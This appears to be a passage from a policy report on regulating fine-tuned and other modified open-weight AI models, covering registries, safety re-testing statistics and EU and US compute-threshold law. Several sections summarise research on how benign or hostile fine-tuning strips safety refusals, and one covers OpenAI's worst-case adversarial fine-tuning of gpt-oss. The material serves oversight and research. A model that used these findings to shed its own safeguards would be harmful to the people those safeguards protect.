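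Compounding outside pharmacies was even harder to monitor. Doctors' offices could prepare sterile drugs in about half the states, and 17 respondents did not know whether their state had any rules for compounding by non-pharmacists. Medical boards tended to investigate only after a complaint. People who modify AI models privately are similarly hard to monitor.

*Quality Supply Chain Topics*, an FDA presentation (Batista, 2026), confirms that traditional compounding pharmacies still do not register with the agency or report what they make. Outsourcing facilities must report their products twice a year, but in April 2016, 40 of the 59 had failed to file some or all of their reports. The FDA kept the reports it received in separate spreadsheets and had not taken action over missing reports alone. Once it could analyse the data, it used them to look for supply risks in certain drugs, including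 opioids. Batista also notes that when firms repackage and relabel an ingredient, a compounder may struggle to find out who made it. Someone who downloads a model that has been repackaged five times has the same difficulty.

### What a registry entry would need to hold

A registry could fill some of these gaps. The most detailed proposal, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), calls on national governments to make developers register the most powerful models before public release, but not seek permission. For instance, a model would qualify if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field such as biological sequences. The developer would report its identity and the model's size, training compute, data, security and test results, and check the entry twice a year.

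To limit paperwork, related models would share a "family" entry. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute, data or a specific dangerous capability by a set margin, such as 20 percent. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

This works for a company updating its own product, but it would miss many of the changes that matter in modified versions. A small adapter can undo the safety training without coming near the margins for size, compute or data. A capability test might not detect that either, because the model may already have had the knowledge and only refused to share it. The proposal also relies on a developer to keep the family's entry up to date, but an open-weight model's derivatives can come from thousands of makers who don't know one another.

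An entry for a modified version could be shorter than one for an original model because it could refer to the parent's entry for size, architecture and most of the training data. It would need some other fields, and Hugging Face already has part of the information.

| Field | Purpose | Available on Hugging Face now? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of each parent | Finding every descendant of a flawed model | If the uploader declares it |
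| Fingerprint of the file | Recognizing exact copies under other names | The host can compute it |
| Kind of change and data used | Judging whether earlier tests still apply | The kind, if declared; the data, if the maker describes it |
| Tests run on this version, and results taken over from the parent | Showing what anyone has actually checked | If the maker describes them |
| Safeguards kept, removed or rebuilt | Identifying versions that need early attention | If the maker describes them |
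| Legal name and contact details of the maker | Reaching someone who can answer for the model | Usually only an account name |
| Release date, status and places of distribution | Tracking spread and withdrawal | Only for Hugging Face itself |

A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from the file. Identical files have the same code, but any change produces a different one, so a compressed copy would have to be linked to its source through its declared parent.

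The field for legal names would cause the most trouble. McKernon and colleagues would accept registrations only from a legally recognizable entity. That is a fair demand of a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations, but it would exclude many hobbyists or drive them to work in secret. The main penalties they propose, fines based on a developer's turnover and a rule that businesses may use only registered models, also suit companies better. The rule could work on a software firm that sells a modified MedGemma to clinics, because the clinics would ask for the registration. Neither penalty would have much effect on someone who shares a model anonymously and sells nothing.

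## Testing whether the original safety evaluation still holds

A registry can record which test results a modified version inherited from the original model, but someone still has to check whether those results apply. The basic method is to give both models the same harmful requests and compare the share that each answers harmfully. Researchers call this share the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is only a plainly worded question.

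### How to run the comparison

The clinic in Portugal should start with MedGemma exactly as downloaded as its baseline, so that it can measure what its own training changed. It should test this baseline itself rather than copy scores from Google's model card, since small differences in settings can change a score. The clinic can't repeat Google's tests unless Google shares the prompts, so it needs either a public test set or Google's help.

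The clinic then runs both models the way its doctors will use the new one, with the same standing instructions, filters, language and temperature (a setting that controls how random each answer is). People can label a few hundred answers by hand. For thousands, testers usually have another model, called a judge, label each answer as harmful or safe, and then check a sample of its labels.

Before it sees the results, the clinic should set the largest increase in harmful answers it will accept, such as one extra per hundred prompts, and pass the modified version only if the data rule out a larger increase. Finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally safe. If each fails on 4 of 200 prompts, the modified version's true failure rate could still be 2.7 percentage points higher than the original's, or more than double. The margin should be much tighter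 for advice on poisoning someone than for insults.

### Harmless training often weakens safeguards

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary question-and-answer datasets that contained nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study and reports that both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Researchers have found the same effect in many newer models.

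*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the broadest measurements. The researchers fine-tuned five models on four routine tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, with 9,000 examples per task. They tested each version on three sets of harmful requests, then applied their own repair and tested again. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks and test sets.

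| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| Average | 32.21 | 39.91 | 28.44 |

The failure rate rose by 7.7 points on average, but the change varied widely between models. GLM-4-9B's rate barely changed, while Qwen3-1.7B's rose by more than 13 points. The change also depended on the training task. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B to sort news stories raised its failure rate from 41 to 60 percent, far more than the other three tasks did. A regulator therefore can't just adjust the original developer's results by a fixed amount. The original models also failed on almost a third of these prompts, so requiring a modified model to be as safe as the original may be a low standard.

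*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) offers evidence that fine-tuning does not weaken safety simply by damaging the model so that it follows all instructions badly. Training one speech model on harmless data raised its harmful compliance on a standard test by 53 points, while its score on a reasoning test fell by only about 5. The content of the training data seems to matter more than the act of training. When Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, instead of answers written by people, it lost far less of its safety.

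Fine-tuning can also leave safety intact or improve it. The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. If so, the finding is encouraging about supervised services, but we can infer little from it about downloaded weights.

### Medical, legal and financial versions

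Medical models have received the most attention. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries in ten categories, many of them phrased as professional questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with safety training, gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent. UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 percent, and most of these included guidance that someone could act on. Another medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to only 4.8 percent. A hospital therefore learns very little about a model's risk from knowing that it is a medical fine-tune.

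A third version, Aloe-Beta, shows why the choice of baseline matters. Its rate of 23.9 percent was well below the 38.9 percent of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model from another developer, but far above the 1.6 percent of the Llama instruct model. A maker could truthfully publish either comparison, so a regime for testing whether vetting still holds has to use the vetted model of the same family as the baseline.

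The instruct model's average failure rate across the ten categories was 1.6 percent, but it failed on 13 of the 110 queries (11.8 percent) about illegal organ removal and anaesthesia. Those 13 answers were most of its roughly 18 unsafe answers on the whole test. A low average can therefore hide a category that is well over the limit.

In another controlled comparison, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests Japanese medical conversations over several turns, found that medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a 32-billion-parameter one from 6.40 to 4.85. The larger model's score fell more, so size offered no protection. By contrast, *SafeMed-R1* (2026) trained a medical model with safety as an explicit goal and reports about 3 to 5 percent less unsafe behaviour than the base model showed under adversarial tests.

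Two studies can also disagree about the same family of models. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which covers models that would direct a care robot, UltraMedical was safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different baselines. Neither result establishes how safe UltraMedical is in general, so a hospital should give more weight to the test that more closely resembles its own use.

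There is less evidence on legal and financial models. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on health, legal and financial data in 216 runs. Among the models with safety training, attack success rose by only 3.3 points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, in a Gemma model trained on health data. But the 200 test prompts were general harmful requests, which may miss the ways a legal assistant goes wrong, such as helping a client hide assets. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found so few standard safety tests in law and finance that it introduced its own, with 201 and 142 prompts.

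Patients also need more from a model than refusals of harmful requests. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports almost no correlation between a model's factual accuracy and its use of risky language, such as unwarranted certainty. Models with further medical pre-training became more overconfident. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 clinical cases. All did well on clean versions, but their performance diverged sharply when the cases were written in a more realistic, disordered way. Compressed models looked stable because their answers seldom changed, but their performance had collapsed. This weakens the case for assuming, without testing, that a compressed copy is equivalent to its parent.

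### What an audit of public versions found

In most experiments, researchers train the modified versions themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead examined models that other people had published on Hugging Face. They started with about 2,700 models tagged as derivatives of four small models and used keywords to narrow these to about 1,300. They then used another model to check whether each model card described the task, training method, data and safety. They chose a varied set by hand from the best-documented models, including some deliberately unsafe versions, and tested 14 models in two families on 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks.

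The benchmarks measured refusal of harmful requests, refusal to assist cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. General ability declined most clearly, by more than 9 points in both families. In the Llama family, safety fell by 4.9 points on average. In the Qwen family, safety rose slightly, but the modified versions refused many more harmless questions, losing about 20 points on that measure. One Qwen version became 18 points safer but almost 30 points worse at answering harmless questions, so it would have looked like a success if tested only on harmful requests.

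The Llama average includes the raw model from which Meta made the vetted instruct version. This model is not a descendant of the vetted one, and it scored far lower on safety. Excluding it leaves seven models and reduces the average safety loss from 4.9 to 3.1 points, and the loss on cyberattacks from 4.8 to 0.6. One further model accounts for most of the remaining loss. With so few models, chosen by hand, these averages are weak evidence about the millions of models on Hugging Face. The spread is more informative, since some versions lost 14 points of safety and others gained 6.

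Model cards did not show which modified versions had become less safe. Models ranged from nearly unchanged to much worse whether or not their cards included safety notes. One version whose name advertised the removal of its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original on safety, a smaller drop than that of a version trained to write code. A regulator can learn what a maker intended from a model card, but has to run the tests to find out how safe the modified model is.

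### Why repeated tests give different answers

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score changes for trivial reasons. They fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, five times each, and saved 150 versions during training. The five runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings produced versions that complied with 73 percent or 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed.

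This matters most for a maker who retrains regularly. If the clinic updates its model every month with the same recipe and new notes, January's test doesn't cover February's version. The original test still applies to an exact copy, but even an exact copy's answers vary when the temperature is above zero. One of the team's models scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another, so a tester who asks each question only once may miss a harmful answer.

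The judge is another source of error. Wang and colleagues mostly used a judge that marked about 43 percent of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers as harmful. On a sample of 2,400 answers, a second judge marked only 80, or about 3 percent. Harmful answers were more common after fine-tuning according to both judges, so the direction of the result was the same. But under a law that set a maximum rate of, say, 5 percent, the same model could pass or fail depending on the judge.

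Some evaluation errors have simple causes. Paramkusham detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but one model used curly apostrophes, so the search missed those phrases. The model's measured attack success rate was therefore several times too high, which looked like a collapse of safety in the first analysis.

Fine-tuning can also distort safety scores by narrowing what a model can say. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Two of the datasets taught the models to reply with a single letter or word. Some models then gave similarly short, meaningless answers to harmful requests, and the judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the share of replies judged unsafe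 rose from 27 to 49 percent after training on multiple-choice science questions. Much of that rise may have come from the model losing its ability to write rather than becoming less safe.

They recommend measuring the coherence of the answers alongside their safety, and choosing the version to test by its performance on the task, as a real modifier would. When they did this, safety often held up. Training the same Qwen model on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 58 to 73 percent and cut its harmfulness from 27 to 8.5 percent. Safety tended to fall early in training and recover later, so a researcher who stops early may report damage that a finished product would not have.

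Their results also depended on the test set. A Llama model trained on the same mathematics problems was safer than the original model on one set of prompts and less safe on another. A modifier who chooses the benchmark after seeing the results can probably find one that the model passes. The prompts, judge and settings therefore have to be chosen before testing, and somebody other than the modifier should help choose them.

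### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the original gives harmful answers to 2 percent of prompts and the tester wants to notice a rise to 4 percent. The tester accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This second figure is the power of the test. The number of prompts for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

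where p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.04, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match the two chances. The result is about 1,140 prompts per model.

A different calculation applies when a model has no failures in the test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n. With 3,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.1 percent.

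| Prompts per model | Smallest rise from 2 percent that the test would probably detect | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 142 (the finance test above) | to about 10 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 200 (Paramkusham) | to about 8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 440 (Fraser and colleagues) | to just under 6 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 1,140 | to 4 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 3,000 | to about 3 percent | 0.1 percent |

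Several of the tests in this literature could therefore miss a doubling or even a tripling of a low failure rate. The same arithmetic applies to drugs. The New England Compounding Center tested one of the vials it recalled in 2002, and a clean result from a single vial is compatible with contamination of up to 95 percent of the lot. Model testers have the advantage that they can ask thousands of questions without using up the product, but the questions are not all alike, as vials in a lot are meant to be.

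The figure of 1,140 assumes that the two sets of answers are statistically independent. A tester who gives both models the same prompts can compare them using only the prompts on which the verdict changed. If the modified version still fails wherever the original failed, about 390 prompts are enough. In practice, the number needed will be between these two figures.

Other complications raise the number of prompts needed. Prompts on one topic tend to succeed or fail together, so ten variations of a question carry less information than ten different questions. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the tester needs 1.9 times as many, or about 2,170 instead of 1,140. If the judge wrongly flags 3 percent of safe answers, the requirement rises from 1,140 to about 2,300.

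Adding more prompts of one kind doesn't extend the result to questions of another kind. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that five open-weight models complied with 14.7 percent of harmful requests about human trafficking and 85.7 percent of those about surveillance. A bound of 0.1 percent from 3,000 questions about weapons would not apply to questions about stalking, and a bound from English questions would be weak evidence about Portuguese ones. The bound also wouldn't cover a user who keeps rephrasing a question until the model complies.

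### Repairing a version that fails

A modifier whose version fails can retrain it or try to repair it. Wang and colleagues extract a small add-on from a safe model once, then attach it to later fine-tuned versions of the same model with a little adjustment. This lowered average attack success to 28.44 percent, below that of the originals, and barely changed task accuracy. But two of the five models in the table above, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, remained less safe than their originals after the repair. The team also compared its method with three others on Qwen2.5-7B, and all three improved safety, but none restored it to the original level on the two test sets in that comparison.

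Repairs can make a model less accurate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, one of those three methods, on a Llama model trained for mathematics. The safest repaired version cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 2.5 percent, but accuracy dropped from 68 to 50 percent. A milder setting cut harmful answers to 3.2 percent and kept almost all of the accuracy. SafeLoRA made one Qwen model both less safe and less accurate. Paramkusham tried three ways of preserving safety, and none reduced harmful answers in the safety-trained models. One of them, which mixed examples of safe conversation into the training data, raised attack success by almost 10 points on average.

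Han and Takahashi likewise take a correction from the original model and apply it to its descendants. In their Llama family, the correction raised safety by 8.5 points, more than reversing the average loss of 4.9. On Qwen, safety gains came with larger increases in refusals of harmless questions and larger losses in general ability than on Llama. They do not claim that the correction withstands attackers who adapt to it. An original developer could still publish such a correction for a whole model family, which would help modifiers who lack the skill to make their own.

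The modifier can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. Li and colleagues tested four such filters. Three blocked at least 97 percent of the dangerous medical queries but also blocked between 4 and 7 percent of ordinary clinical questions. The fourth blocked almost no ordinary questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones. With one of the stricter filters, the safest Llama model almost never gave a harmful answer, but its score for safe and useful replies fell from 96 to about 1 because the filter returned a bare refusal. A bare refusal may itself be dangerous for a patient asking about an overdose.

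A repaired model is another modified version, so the modifier has to run the whole comparison again. These methods also depend on the modifier wanting a safe model, and one who doesn't is harder to guard against. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo attempts to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Keeping harmful material out of the original training data seems harder to undo, but only the original developer can do that.

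### Testing the worst case before release

All of these tests are run after the modification and need the modifier's cooperation or at least a copy of the model. Before release, the original developer can also estimate what the most capable hostile modifier could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by trying to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

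The researchers compared the hostile version of gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four internal biology tests, the hostile version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the hostile version scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training made little difference. The hostile version was somewhat stronger in biology than other open-weight models, scoring about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

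Such a study appeals to regulators because it covers every version derived from a model. If the worst version that a well-funded expert can build is still tolerable, the thousands of ordinary derivatives are unlikely to give more help with biological weapons, so nobody has to test each of them for it. Testing versions after they are built cannot offer this assurance, because people who intend harm will not submit theirs.

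But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the maximum risk, because their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not add back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. Later modifiers will also have better methods and tools than were available in August 2025, and can apply them to the same weights. The study therefore supports a judgement about the risk at release, which someone should revisit as techniques improve.

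If every developer shows only that its release adds little to what existing models can already do, a series of small steps can still carry open-weight models past a dangerous level. The OpenAI team raises this point and argues that developers should also look at absolute risk. It expects that even small open models may reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. At that point, the result of a worst-case test would become a reason to withhold the weights, since no test of derivatives could undo the release.

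A worst-case study shows how much a model could help an attacker in the areas tested, but it doesn't answer the clinic's question of whether a well-meant fine-tune will give a patient dangerous advice about a drug. UltraMedical's 61 percent is that kind of failure, and a hospital could discover it only by testing UltraMedical. A regime needs both worst-case tests of the original model for catastrophic misuse and comparisons of individual versions for harms that depend on how people use them.

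## Reading what current AI law requires of modifiers

Few modifiers have a legal duty to run any of these tests. Legislators wrote the AI laws in force at the end of 2026 mainly for companies that train the largest models, and those laws cover a modifier only if it meets a set condition, usually using a certain amount of training compute. American compounding law, by contrast, makes full regulation the default. Older laws also apply to modifiers. The clinic in Portugal, for example, must comply with data protection law and, depending on what its model does, medical device law.

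### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. Under the act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the act includes no test for when this happens. The European Commission (2025) supplied a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published that July.

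Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since "significant" is hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative threshold, which a modification meets if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of extra training takes more compute on a larger model.

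Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it either, they use a third of the figure at which the original model's legal class normally begins:

- 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk
- 10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model

These fallback values are strict. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the true threshold is 3 × 10²⁵, about nine times the fallback. An original developer can therefore spare some modifiers from becoming providers by publishing how much compute it used to train the model.

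The clinic is nowhere near either value. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the clinic trains the version of MedGemma with four billion weights on 5,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That takes about

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁷) = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Even the lower fallback threshold is about 90,000 times the compute the clinic used, and to reach it the clinic would have to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

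A start-up could meet this threshold. Suppose a firm with annual revenue of $20 million takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and retrains it on code and technical documents, using another 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the firm rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed, the retraining costs about $56 million, which would presumably come from investors. The retraining uses 44 percent of the original compute, so the start-up becomes a provider.

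### What the new provider owes

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, but only for the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative duties, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

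The start-up has many more duties because it began with a model in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission presumes that its version is in that class too. The start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. It then has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open licence does not exempt it from these duties. The start-up can contest the classification, but it has to prove that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class.

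The European Commission's online summary of the guidelines describes a modifier's duties as documenting the changes and the new training data. That is fair for ordinary models, but a start-up that relied on it here would miss its most expensive obligations.

### Smaller changes and the original developer's own updates

Below one third, neither the act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for the modified version, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, perhaps with an exception for versions that modifiers release under their own names. But the original provider may not know about the change, and the act does not require the modifier to report it. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties into their licences. This is risky for open-weight developers, because a licence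 that limits the right to modify a model can disqualify them from the open-source exemption. The Commission does permit some proportionate restrictions for safety.

The guidelines also leave open whether successive changes count together. The start-up could split its retraining into four rounds of 10²⁵ operations, each about 11 percent of the original compute. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case the Commission adds up the rounds. The problem is harder when a different modifier does each round, as in the deepest family trees on Hugging Face. A model could change a great deal along such a chain without any single modifier using a third of the original compute.

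Suppose someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model with a day of rented computing and uploads the result anonymously. The compute used is far below the one-third threshold, but that threshold is only indicative, and removing safeguards could significantly change a model's systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat the uploader as a provider without contradicting its own test. It probably won't, because its summary presents the threshold as the rule and says that most fine-tuning falls below it. The act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude a hobbyist's free upload. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

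None of this applies to an original developer that updates its own model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to cover everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do for it, including distillation, compression and merging. On this reading, Google did not create a new model when it trained Gemma 3 further to make MedGemma, but an outside company doing the same work with enough compute would have.

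The Commission's reason is that developers build models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Original developers remain under oversight because their duties continue through every update. They have to keep the documentation current and, for models with systemic risk, continue assessing and reducing the risks.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's paid service, it is unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers never hold the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier.

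### High-risk systems and the new bans

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that people build around models. It classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or certain medical devices. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, or puts their own name on a high-risk one.

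A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, and it either affects compliance with the act or changes the system's intended purpose. The amount of compute does not matter, so a small adapter can be enough. The new provider takes over the duties for that system, including risk management, human oversight and a new conformity assessment. The previous provider must supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

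The clinic's note-structuring tool is probably not high-risk, but a version that recommended diagnoses probably would be, because it would likely count as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in the first group that are on the market before the deadline come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A hospital or employer could bring an older system under the rules by substantially modifying it.

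The same regulation added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans cover systems designed for this purpose and, according to Orrick, systems that lack reasonable safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

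For someone who strips the safeguards from an image model, these bans matter far more than the one-third threshold because they apply at any amount of compute. It is less certain that they cover uploading weights alone, since they concern AI systems and a file of weights may count only as a model. Anyone who builds the file into a working app has a much weaker argument that the bans don't apply.

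The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 regulation did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

The regulation gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, new powers to inspect and penalize, but sources disagree about what those powers cover. Orrick describes them as covering systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes them as covering providers of general-purpose models instead. Orrick's account seems more likely, since the original act already gave the Commission powers over those providers. If Orrick is right,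 national authorities will supervise most companies that build products on somebody else's model.

The clinic does have one small duty under the act: like every organization that uses AI, it must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, whatever the level of risk. Before the 2026 regulation softened this duty, organizations had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### Whose compute counts in three American states

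California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in its main duties in 2027 and 2028. All three apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

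All three acts count compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The start-up's model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train originally and 4 × 10²⁵ to retrain. The total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold, but the start-up's own share is less than half the threshold. Its duties therefore depend on whether it must count compute that somebody else used.

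Most published readings suggest that the compute used to train the original model counts toward a modifier's total. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that California's statute "seems to say yes", but considers the matter unsettled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the compute threshold as cumulative. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered.

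The definition of a developer supports the opposite answer. The statutory text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The start-up has trained a model whose total compute exceeds 10²⁶, but it has not used that much compute itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. One could reply that the threshold includes the original run by definition, so a person who retrains the model meets it by adding to that run.

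The narrower reading, that a modifier has to count only its own compute, is probably correct. In the findings that introduce SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Under the broader reading, even a hobbyist who trained a small adapter for an open-weight model could become a frontier developer if the original model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Still, the wording leaves enough doubt that a company near the threshold should take legal advice.

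The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is worded slightly differently. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, and omits the separate phrase about how much computing power that person has used. A modifier therefore has a somewhat weaker defence in Illinois, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical", as they are for a company that trains a model from scratch.

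If the compute used to train the original model counts, many modifiers won't be able to calculate the total. Curl gives the example of Alibaba, which did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen. The state acts have no fallback values like those in the EU guidelines.

Officials may be able to clear this up. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It must consider whether people can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The statute only allows the department to make recommendations to the legislature, although Curl writes that the department can update the definition. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make rules and could probably act sooner.

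Distillation is a clearer omission. The original RAISE Act had a clause covering models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendments removed it. A company can now distill a frontier model and stay outside the act if its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations. Curl sees the same weakness in SB 53 and suggests that California may have to count the larger model's compute as well.

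### What the $500 million line leaves out

Even a modifier that qualifies as a frontier developer avoids most of the duties unless it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All three states reserve those duties for developers above this threshold, which they call "large frontier developers".

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
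|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes; from 2028 in Illinois |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
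| File a statement of ownership and contacts with the state | No | In New York and Illinois, from 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | In Illinois, from 2028 |

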